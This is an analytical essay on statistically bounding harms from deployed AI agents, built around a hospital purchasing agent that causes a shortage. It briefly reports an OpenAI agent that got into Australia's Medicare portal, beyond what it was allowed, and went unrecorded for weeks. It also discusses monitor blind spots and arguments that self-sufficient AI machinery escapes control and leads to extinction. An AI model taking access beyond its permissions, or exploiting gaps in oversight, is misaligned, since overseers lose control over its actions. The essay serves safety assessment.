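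A large enough comparison can bound an effect even when it finds no difference. If 158,000 operations in each group showed the same rate of postponement, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the agent raises that rate by less than about 0.07 percentage points. This bound would cover only one variable at the hospitals in the comparison.

### When the comparison group is affected too

The method fails if the agent also affects the hospitals without it. Suppose the safety team compares its 20 hospitals with others nearby, and that the agent's order leads to five extra postponements per 1,000 operations wherever supplies run short:

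| Where supplies run short | Change with the agent | Change without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the group's hospitals | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Only in the nearby hospitals | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Everywhere | +5 | +5 | 0 |

The shortage in the purchasing example fits the second row. The agent would appear to prevent five postponements per 1,000 operations, when it had caused those postponements at neighboring hospitals. More data would make the team more confident in this mistaken estimate without correcting it.

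Statisticians call this spillover, or interference. The usual remedy is to compare larger units that don't affect each other. If each supplier served only one region, the health service could allow purchasing agents in some regions and not others, then compare the regions, counting every hospital in each. But a country has far fewer regions than hospitals, so chance differences matter more, and if a supplier sells nationwide, purchasing in one region can still affect hospitals in another.

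Some effects leave no unaffected group for comparison, because once nearly everyone uses a technology, even people who don't use it may read text it wrote or compete with firms that use it. Staged release provides a comparison group only until the last stage, so it can't measure the effects of a factory closure ten years later. Early results can also go out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users may change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. Nurses still getting used to new boxes, for example, may not behave like nurses who have had them for a year.

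### A thousand indicators

If the team doesn't know which outcome to compare, it could compare all the ones hospitals already record, such as infections, overtime, falls, staff sickness and expired stock. This takes little extra work and could reveal surprising effects. For instance, if nurses forget about boxes under the beds, the waste records may show more expired supplies.

Some of the numbers will look alarming by chance. If the team tests 1,000 series that the agent doesn't affect, each at the 5% level, it should expect about 50 false alarms. It can avoid most of them by dividing 5% by 1,000 and raising an alarm only for changes that would occur by chance at most once in 20,000 tests. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most about 5%.

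The stricter significance level makes small effects very hard to find. With 158,000 operations in each group, the original test would detect a rise from 1% to 1.1% about four times in five. At the stricter level, the test would detect it only about one time in nine. Restoring the original detection rate would take about 475,000 operations per group, or nearly five years of operations. The team could instead treat the 50 alarms as leads and retest those series on new data, where only two or three would raise a false alarm again. Retesting is usually the better choice, but the harm continues while the team waits for the new data.

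People also have to be able to trace an alarm to its cause. *The Tell-Tale Heart* compared hospital admissions with prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar painkiller. Admissions for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, and rose and fell closely with prescriptions. To check that people weren't simply going to hospital more often, the researchers looked at admissions for appendicitis, for pneumonia and influenza, and for ruptures and bulges of the main artery, and found no matching pattern. This check was sensible, but it couldn't rule out the many other things that became more and less common in those years. The researchers also already knew which drugs to suspect, whereas an official who saw only the heart attacks would have had a long list of possible causes.

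*CIRCLE* (2026) recommends monitoring AI at several levels of an organisation at once. In its school example, the district would look for differences between schools that no single school could notice, without continuously surveilling individuals. For hospitals, a regional health authority could similarly collect stock levels, but it would still have to trace any shortage to the agent.

### Summaries of AI use

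AI companies hold much of the missing information about who uses AI and for what, but they can't publish people's conversations. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a system it described in late 2024. A language model describes each conversation without its private details, software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, so staff see "people asking for help with job applications" and not any one applicant.

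Such summaries show how many people are exposed, which drug-safety reports do not. Mengesha and colleagues needed a similar figure from OpenAI to distinguish growing harm from growing use. OpenAI reported that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

However, the summaries cover only the conversation itself. OpenAI's figure, for example, doesn't show what happened to those users the next day. A summary of the purchasing agent's work would be something like "comparing prices and ordering medical supplies", which is accurate but doesn't mention a shortage. The agent's work might not appear at all, because one hospital group could be too small to meet the privacy threshold. Rare uses can still have large effects, for example through a single large order.

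Researchers could learn much more by linking summaries of use to records of outcomes, for example by comparing towns where people began using AI for medical advice at different times. They would need to know roughly where and when use grew, which is hard to publish in enough detail without identifying anyone. Without this information, outsiders sometimes have to work out who is using the software.

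### Petrol prices in Germany

Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used price data to infer which stations had adopted it. They looked for a sudden, lasting change in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became common.

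Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its market is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions made at the brands' headquarters. A brand's decision to introduce the software across its stations makes each station more likely to adopt it, for reasons largely unrelated to local conditions.

Adopting the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, but only at stations with competitors nearby. According to an earlier version of the paper by Assad and colleagues, where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the economists, puts the increase at 30% in markets of two or three stations where every station had the software.

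This pattern is the best part of the evidence. Better forecasts of demand should also have helped stations with no competitors, so it is more likely that stations using the programs competed less fiercely with one another. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, say more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition". The researchers inferred which stations had the software and probably got some wrong.

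Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, and a station operator watching only their own software would have seen a program that set profitable prices. The economists could find the effect because they had comprehensive, high-frequency price data. German stations have to report their price changes to the competition authority, which makes them available to services that help drivers find cheap petrol. The data also covered thousands of stations, which adopted the software at different times and some of which had no competitor. Comparing whole local markets let the economists measure the effect of one station's software on another, which would have distorted a comparison of individual stations.

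### A health-risk score in the United States

The other case is one of the commercial algorithms that American health systems use to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help. It affects millions of people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This comparison did not require an estimate of adoption dates.

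The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict costs well and still rank sicker people below healthier ones. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

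A monitor that checked predicted costs against real ones would have missed this disparity. The researchers found it because they could compare each patient's score with their health and race, and because they asked whether the score meant the same thing for everyone. They didn't have to predict what would have happened without the algorithm, since the disparity was visible among patients with equal scores. To learn how much worse those patients' health became as a result, someone would have to estimate what the extra help would have done for them.

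In both cases, somebody had already recorded the outcome for another purpose, in enough detail to connect it with the software. Similar records could make the shortage discoverable. If hospitals had to report their stock every day, as petrol stations report prices, and purchasing groups published large changes of supplier, an outsider could look for hospitals whose stock fell soon after a change. A fall after one order could have several causes, but a few hundred such orders by many agents could reveal a pattern. The stock reports still wouldn't include the nurses' bedside boxes.

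## What a record of operation can prove

After a year of purchasing, the hospital group has thousands of orders on file and no alarms from its three monitors. The safety team wants to use this record as evidence in its safety case. A clean record supports a numerical limit on how often the agent fails, though usually a weaker one than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on any one task with probability p, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, find the value at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

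$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 10,000, or 0.03%.

This is 95% confidence in the classical sense, which Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. A system that fails more often than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system meets the limit, which would also depend on what people knew about it beforehand.

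Even a limit of 0.03% would allow 3,000 failures a day in a popular AI service, which might carry out ten million tasks daily. The purchasing agent places 100 orders a week, or 5,200 a year. After a year without failures, the rule still allows a rate of three failures per 5,200 orders. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next year is 95%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the monitor's sensitivity is s, meaning that it reports a share s of failures, then a task produces a reported failure with probability ps, and the limit becomes

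$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}$$

A monitor that catches one failure in ten raises the limit from 3,000 to 30,000 failures a day. If the sensitivity s is zero, the record sets no limit, because it would be clean whatever the agent did. The group's three monitors have zero sensitivity to shortages at other hospitals, so a year without alerts is no better evidence about those shortages than a day without alerts.

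The team also has to estimate s. Suppose testers plant 100 failures and the monitor reports 10 of them. The best estimate of s is 10%, but the true figure could easily be 5.5%, which would allow about 55,000 failures a day.

### Very low failure rates

The rule also gives the length of record needed to support a claim. The group would need 3,000 clean years to support, from the record alone, a claim that the agent has less than a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a ward to run out of the product. Supporting the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion clean flight-hours, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

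Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for excessive testing. They found that this was true of reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But programmers may make the same mistake in both versions, and showing that they haven't would take as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

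In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every failure probability as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If the agent has had one clean year, the assessor should give it about even odds of another, and would need 99 clean years to be 99% sure that the next will be clean. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, justifies stronger claims, but they don't think it justifies nearly strong enough ones.

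Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, and engineers have good reasons for some very strong claims. Many of those reasons come from how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That is a far better argument than any number of years without an explosion. Engineers have few arguments of this kind about what a large AI model will do, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing it as a black box gives very low confidence.

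### Counting what the team already knew

The team already has some opinion of how often the system will fail, because it has run trials and may know how similar agents did elsewhere. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require the team to use this evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which invites people to invent numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of all the probability distributions consistent with those beliefs, the method then uses the one that makes the system look worst.

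Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that the agent fails on at most one task in 10,000 (b). All it will commit to beforehand is some confidence, a, that the agent meets a stricter target of one in 100,000 (ε). The worst case consistent with this is that the failure rate is either exactly ε, with probability a, or just above b. After n clean tasks, the team's confidence is at least

$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

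| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the stricter target | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three would require about 30,000. Good prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but the result in the bottom row rests entirely on the prior evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that when a failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing, the beliefs put into the method strongly influence its results.

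Being conservative can also require many more test requests. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely, 4,602 requests without a failure are enough. An assessor who specifies only the probabilities of three ranges of failure rate, taken from those same beliefs, needs 46,861.

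The method helps most when a program might have no faults at all. If the team was 90% sure of that beforehand, then after one clean year it can be 97% sure of a second, even in the worst case. The assessor with no prior opinion had only even odds. A team might reasonably be 90% sure that the simple guard that checks whether a ward has three days' stock has no faults. I doubt that anyone could justify that confidence for the agent, and a single failure would prove that it has faults.

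Developers can also limit how much they risk while the record is short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by other researchers called confidence bootstrapping. A company puts a few self-driving cars on the road, uses their safe operation to justify a claim about the near future only, and then adds a few more. In the same way, the hospital group could start the agent in one hospital before adding others. This keeps early failures small, but each expansion still relies on the next hospitals being like the earlier ones.

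### When the record describes a different system

All these calculations assume that the next task is statistically like the ones in the record. A general-purpose agent breaks this assumption in several ways.

The agent's work changes, and the upper limit depends on the type of task. Suppose that 9,900 of its 10,000 clean tasks were repeat orders and 100 were changes of supplier. The upper limit is about 0.03% for repeat orders and 3% for changes of supplier. The record gives no limit for theatre schedules, which the agent has never handled. If the group quotes one figure for all "tasks" and the agent then spends a week changing suppliers, that figure will be too low.

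The agent can change too, and when its developer replaces the underlying model, the team can't simply add the new model's clean tasks to the old one's. It can carry over some of the record if it has independent evidence that the new model is at least as good, and statisticians have worked out how to do this cautiously. After a failure, engineers tend to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. It is stricter to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. For the assessor in the last example who began with no opinion, one failure then raises the total needed from 4,602 requests to 9,229.

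The tasks also aren't independent, because one model does all of them. Salako and Zhao calculated how confident an assessor can be if she thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. Her worst-case confidence at first rises with each failure-free test, much as it would if she were sure the tests were independent, but then it stops rising and eventually falls towards zero.

The longer an agent runs without a failure, the more its record suggests that the orders were all alike. If they are so alike that an agent that gets the first one right will get them all right, then an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of failing the first order, and therefore every order, has a 99.9% chance of completing 50,000 orders without a failure. If the orders are independent, an agent that fails on only one in 20,000 has about an 8% chance of the same record. Salako and Zhao give two everyday explanations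 for such a run: the tests were too easy, or whoever marked them didn't recognise a failure.

Finally, a record may omit details that matter. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and many logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure. After one failure, an assessor needs further successes to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and allows for both kinds, can need about 1,000 times as many as one who ignores the distinction. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes is enough. Sorting the failures is also hard, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed if the monitor hadn't braked.

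### Kinds of event nobody has seen yet

The rule of three requires a definition of failure. A different calculation estimates the share of future cases that will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose staff send in 200 reports about the agent, and the team sorts them into kinds, such as "late delivery" or "wrong size of glove". Some kinds come up dozens of times, but 40 of the reports are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

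$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{40}{200} = 20\%$$

N is the number of reports, and N₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind. The estimate works because any of the 200 reports could have arrived last, and it would then have been of a new kind only if no other report was of the same kind. That is true of 40 of the 200, or 20%. The estimate is rough with so few reports. If another 20 kinds had each come up exactly twice, a 95% interval would run from about 12% to 28%.

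This is the closest the team can get to testing its safety case's assumption that price, delay and fraud are the only ways to do serious harm. If a fifth of new reports are of kinds the team has never seen, its list of problems is unfinished. If only two of the last 2,000 reports described a problem that no other report did, the team has some evidence that the list is nearly complete.

However, it is evidence only about things people report. A kind of event that nobody reports doesn't appear among the 200, and the 20% estimate doesn't account for it. The outside hospitals don't know whom to write to, so the shortage could continue for years while N₁ fell to zero. The 20% is also a share of reports and doesn't measure severity, so one of the new kinds could be worse than everything on file.

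The estimate also depends on how the reports are sorted. If the reporting form has only three tick-boxes, for price, delay and fraud, soon no report will be the only one of its kind, and the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of problem will be 0%. A new model or task can also introduce several new kinds of problem at once, which a count of old reports would not predict.

### Safety cases that change during operation

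Since the agent and its surroundings keep changing, the team needs to know when its argument no longer holds. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers treat a safety case as a document for a system's whole life, up to its decommissioning. They cite an old complaint about "safety case shelf-ware", a case that somebody writes, files and never opens again.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, connects a safety case to daily operation through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, or at least no longer supported, and someone has to respond. An ordinary performance figure, such as average delivery time, can get worse without contradicting anything in the case.

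In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed using these indicators for frontier AI. Their system stores the argument in a form that software can check. When an indicator crosses its threshold or the model changes, the software finds the claims that depend on it and alerts the people responsible. They worked through an example about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their proposal does not address whether the original argument was correct.

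For the hospital group, it might look like this:

| What the case relies on | What staff check | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards take supplies as they did in the trial | Boxes taken per trip, weekly | 50% above the trial figure | Visit the ward within three days |
| The price monitor works | Planted overpriced orders, monthly | It misses more than one in five | Staff approve orders above £5,000 |
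| The agent is the one in the trial | Version number, daily | Any change | Repeat the trial |
| Nothing else important has changed | Nothing | Six months pass | The case expires |

The entry about boxes per trip could have led somebody to the bedside stocks, much as a world model's failed prediction could have.

The expiry date is crude, but it is the only entry that doesn't depend on an instrument detecting anything. After six months, the agent has to stop, or go back to repeat orders, until the team has made its case again. This only helps if the team considers new questions at each renewal instead of just changing the date and signing again.

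### How much harm can happen before someone stops it

A team that revises its case quickly can support a claim of a different type. It doesn't have to show that failures are rare, only that each one will be short. If harm accumulates at no more than h per day, staff detect it within D days and stop it within another R days, then

$$\text{harm from one failure} \le h \times (D + R)$$

Suppose a badly chosen product forces the hospitals to postpone at most two operations a day. If staff review postponements every week and need three days to restore the old product, one such failure postpones at most 20 operations. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision to deploy an AI system might do before anyone detects it, and whether people can recover.

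The team could get the limit h from a cap on the agent's actions, provided it knows how much harm one action can do. Most of the remaining uncertainty is usually in D. OpenAI can halt its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, but it took up to 55 days to record that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

This bound holds only if the reviews can detect the harm. Otherwise D has no limit, and neither does the total. If each weekly review has only a one in ten chance of recognising the problem, it takes 29 reviews to be 95% sure of finding it, and the bound rises from 20 operations to 412. By the rule of three again, the number of reviews is roughly 3/s, where s is the chance that a single review recognises the problem.

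The harm also has to stop when the agent stops, and people have to be able to repair it. A hospital can usually reschedule an operation, but cancelling an order doesn't reopen the old supplier's production line. Bloomfield and Rushby mention leaked secrets as another loss that no response can undo.

The rate of harm also must not grow. If it starts at two postponed operations a day but doubles every two days, as it might if each shortage led other hospitals to hoard, there will be about 180 postponements over the ten days instead of 20. A system that does all its damage in one action, such as sending an email, has no useful rate of harm.

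Under these conditions, this is probably the most practical bound. It holds even if failures are frequent, and the team can improve it by working faster, which is much easier than collecting 3,000 years of operation without a failure. But it limits only the harm from each failure, so to bound the total harm in a year, the team must still know roughly how many failures to expect.

### Confidence in the case itself

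Any of these arguments might be mistaken, and a decision-maker needs to know how likely that is. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe people judge a system to be from how confident they are in that judgement. A reviewer might be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion per hour, and she should expect about one in 20 such judgements to be wrong.

Her doubt can easily be larger than the risk it concerns. If a case limits the chance of a disaster to x, and the reviewer has a doubt of δ about the case, then in the worst case the overall chance is about

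$$x + \delta$$

The developer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of disaster. If reviewers are 95% confident in the developer's argument, the overall chance could be as high as 5%, assuming that disaster is certain if the argument is wrong. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but even if reviewers could show that the chance would be at most one in 1,000 in that case, the total could still be about one in 20,000, or 500 times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of modelling, in which assessors ask how wrong they might be and then how wrong that answer might be.

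Doubts add up as well. If an argument needs 20 claims to be true and the reviewers have a 1% doubt about each, their doubt about the conclusion could reach 20%.

In the 2025 paper *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's method to try to put such numbers on a real argument that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but trying to produce them exposed weaknesses in the case and so improved it. They also suggested how to choose which defeaters to investigate first.

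To make the estimates easier to reproduce, the researchers had several language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Other people can repeat this cheaply. But similar models may share blind spots, and their agreement would then make people too confident in the estimates.

### What the EU code requires

Some of these practices are now part of European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that signs the code must report why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report when it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, and normally at least every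 six months for its most capable models.

Providers must also keep gathering information after release. The code suggests feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and talking to people who might be affected. When something goes badly wrong, the provider has to send a first report to the authorities within a fixed time:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
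| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the code, follows this structure. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model may fail. It expects to learn about incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. It focuses on risks of severe harm, including a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A shortage of one hospital product would therefore rarely qualify.

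The deadlines start when the provider learns, or at least suspects, that its model was involved. If nobody connected the shortage with the purchasing agent, the 15 days would never start, even if patients came to serious harm.

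## Arguments that no bound is possible

The hospital group could respond to every gap described so far with another monitor, a better model of its suppliers or a longer record. Some writers argue that no amount of this would be enough. They draw on feedback control, a 1950s law about regulators and the theory of computation. If any of their arguments applies to a system like the purchasing agent, the bound the safety team is looking for can't exist.

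### The control-loop argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, devised this argument, and Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentors, presented it on LessWrong in 2023. It concerns self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning a network of machines that runs its own mines, chip factories and data centres, keeps learning, and no longer needs people to make or repair its parts. The argument goes roughly like this:

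1. To keep outcomes within limits, the machinery has to sense its surroundings, model them, compare likely outcomes with the limits and correct its actions, over and over.
2. Each of these steps covers only part of the machinery's effects.
3. Feedback in the surroundings can amplify the effects that the steps miss.
4. However well anyone designs the machinery, the amplified effects eventually exceed what it can correct.
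5. So the control possible falls short of the control needed.

The losses at each step compound. If each of the four steps covers 90% of what reaches it, the whole loop covers 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The purchasing agent is far from self-sufficient, but it illustrates the second and third premises. The group's monitors didn't track other hospitals' stock, and nobody's model included the nurses' cupboards. Because a production line closed, the loss of one contract led to 30 days of empty shelves.

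Ellen points out that monitors, the obvious remedy, are machinery too and have side effects of their own. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs that could affect each other. Giving each component its own monitor raises the total to 200 components and 19,900 pairs. Most of those pairs don't matter, but somebody has to know which ones do. Checking also takes time, and the component may be acting while the check runs.

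Defenders of the argument cite the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door-sized panel in flight in January 2024. The model was already under closer scrutiny after two fatal crashes, yet workers left out the bolts that held the panel and nobody noticed.

### How much control is enough

The first premise is false for some limits, because people can bound some harms without tracking every effect that might lead to them. A civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb, even if its sensors fail, because too small a share of its fuel is fissile. A bank can enforce a spending cap without knowing what an AI agent buys.

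A defender of the argument can reply that limits eventually fail without maintenance, as the bank's software would. Machinery that needed no people would maintain its own limits, which reintroduces the loop. This is a good reply for machinery that runs itself for centuries, but not for a purchasing agent whose bank employs engineers to maintain its software.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, but the share of effects that a loop covers is the wrong thing to count. A data centre moves countless air molecules that nobody needs to track. The loop has to cover enough of what pushes the outcome towards its limit, and how much is enough depends on the surroundings. A simple model shows this:

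$$e_{t+1} = g(1-c)\,e_t + d$$

Here e is the error in the outcome on a given day, c is the fraction of that error the loop corrects, g is the factor by which the surroundings multiply the remaining error, and d is the new error added each day.

Suppose the total error starts at zero, 10 units of new error arrive each day, and the surroundings double any uncorrected error daily, so g is 2. If the loop corrects 60% of the error each day, existing error shrinks by a fifth daily and the total never exceeds 50 units. If the loop corrects only 40%, the total reaches about 11,800 units after 30 days and keeps growing. The loop is incomplete in both cases, but the total stays bounded in the first, so the fourth premise doesn't follow from the second and third. The loop only needs to correct a share greater than 1 − 1/g, which is half in this example.

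The model assumes that the loop corrects the same share of every kind of error. If the loop fully corrects 99 kinds but misses the hundredth, errors of the hundredth kind still double every day. A defender of the argument should therefore focus on errors that the loop cannot detect.

Will Petillo, who has written summaries of the argument for newcomers, says the main dispute is over this inequality between the control needed and the control possible. In his version, a very capable AI must hold its original goals against constant evolutionary pressure, which takes more control than any system could have. Readers have asked for the proof, but Petillo writes that the claim depends on control theory he doesn't understand well enough to explain, and Ellen's 2023 presentation omits the formal reasoning for brevity.

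Petillo usefully distinguishes making a technology do what it was designed to do from steering its effects on the world. Aircraft engineers are very good at the first. They have put far less effort into the second, such as steering the burdens jets impose on other people or the military aircraft that follow. He thinks critics have the first kind of control in mind when they cite low failure rates, while the argument is about the second. The purchasing agent fits this distinction well, since it was well controlled as a buyer but caused a shortage. But the example of jets mostly shows that people seldom attempt the second kind of control, and doesn't show whether they would fail if they tried.

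One critic on LessWrong objects that none of this could amount to a logical impossibility, because it is easy to describe a toy world in which a control system succeeds, such as the one above with 60% correction. Proponents would have to show that in our world, unlike the toy one, the share a system can correct always falls too low as the system grows. Petillo says that a system's complexity does grow faster than its capacity for control, but he acknowledges that he hasn't yet justified this. The critic is right that the published reasoning establishes a practical difficulty at most. As Ellen says, a severe enough practical difficulty would still be a reason not to build the machinery.

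Another common reply is that a capable system with good values could design itself to be robust. Redundancy can greatly reduce errors. If each copy of a stored bit has an independent one in 1,000 chance of flipping, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Ellen accepts that this works for stored data and for aircraft whose software stays the same. Redundancy is harder to apply to something the system has just learned, because there is no trusted original to compare the copies with.

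A well-meaning system might also find the argument convincing and refuse to become self-sufficient. Petillo answers that somebody else would then build a system that would not refuse. That may be true, but it concerns competition between developers, and the first system would still have stayed within its limits.

### The further claim about extinction

Landry and Ellen also argue that self-sufficient machinery would eventually kill everyone. People often treat this as the same as the control-loop argument, but it needs several more premises. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a short restatement, separates the argument into three stages. First, control methods cannot constrain most of the machinery's effects on its environment. Second, some of those effects help the parts that produced them survive or multiply. Third, because the parts and people need different conditions, the environment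 drifts towards conditions in which people can't live. Ellen calls this last stage substrate-needs convergence.

The process does not require the machinery to have goals. A data centre design will spread if it happens to change its surroundings in a way that leads to more data centres of that design. Computer chips also tolerate temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and manufacturing them requires such conditions. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

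Critics question whether selection must override other influences. Evolution favours reproduction, yet people in many countries now have fewer children than their grandparents did. Most Hindus in India have long declined to eat cows, although cows are an available source of food. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that people and cows depend on the same environment, whereas self-sufficient machines wouldn't depend on ours. Another critic argues that selection needs variation, and that error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes arbitrarily rare. That would stop stored programs from drifting, but it wouldn't stop a system that learns from changing.

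The extinction claim is much more speculative than the control-loop argument, and a safety case doesn't have to settle it. Ellen distinguishes two possible impossibility results. The stronger is that extinction becomes certain in the long run, and the weaker is that nobody can ever soundly guarantee that its probability stays below a chosen level. The weaker result would be enough to defeat a safety case for such machinery, since a safety case has to justify its limit. But Ellen is considering decades to centuries, while most safety cases cover about a year. In the model with 40% correction, the error takes about a month to reach 11,800 units, so a claim covering a shorter period could allow for a smaller error.

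### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published his law of requisite variety in 1956. A regulator faces various disturbances and chooses a response to each, trying to keep the outcome as steady as possible. If V_D is the number of disturbances and V_R the number of responses, then the number of different outcomes is at least

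$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

Suppose a hospital could need anywhere from 1 to 64 extra boxes tomorrow, and the agent can send one to eight crates of eight boxes each. The agent has eight possible responses to 64 possible disturbances. The sensible rule is to round up to the next full crate, which leaves the hospital with zero to seven spare boxes, or eight possible outcomes.

No rule could do better, because the agent has only eight responses to 64 levels of demand and must use at least one response for eight or more levels. If it sends three crates at each of eight different levels of demand, for example, it gets eight different results.

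To turn this into an argument against bounds, someone might reason as follows:

1. A general-purpose agent can disturb its surroundings in far more ways than its supervisors have responses.
2. So many different outcomes remain possible, whatever the supervisors do.
3. Some of those outcomes are harmful.

The third step doesn't follow, because Ashby's law counts the possible outcomes without measuring how bad they are. Seven spare boxes do no harm. But if demand came in hundreds and each crate held 800 boxes, there would still be eight possible outcomes, and the worst would leave 700 boxes in a corridor. A safety team that wants to bound the surplus needs to know whether it could reach 7 boxes or 700, and the law gives only the number of outcomes, which is eight in both cases.

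The first step can also undercount the responses. A supervisor who can only allow or block an action has two responses, but one who makes that choice every minute for an hour has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of choices, more than a billion billion.

The law also requires that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. People often forget this condition when they apply the law to AI. Surroundings that absorb disturbances don't meet it.

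### A thermostat and an epidemic

A thermostat can only turn the heat on or off, yet the room stays within a degree or two of its setting when someone opens a window, the sun comes out or guests arrive. The walls store heat, and a warmer room loses heat faster, so most disturbances fade by themselves and many different ones end in nearly the same temperature. Ashby also described this kind of passive protection, using the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces the effect of many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing without responding to any of them.

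If the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the street, a two-kilowatt heater can keep it at most 20 degrees warmer. When it is −5°C outside, the room won't get above 15°C, whatever the thermostat does.

An epidemic amplifies disturbances. If each infected person infects two others, one infected traveller leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. A traveller who arrives a week earlier, or in a bigger town, can cause a very different epidemic. A health authority that needs a separate response to every outbreak will soon run out of responses, much as in the variety argument.

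But the authority can change how the surroundings respond. If it vaccinates 60% of people, at random and with a vaccine that always works, each case infects only 0.8 others on average. Each infected traveller then leads to an average of five cases, including their own:

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the control loop with 60% correction. The authority doesn't have to detect the travellers or know where they came from, because one response covers them all.

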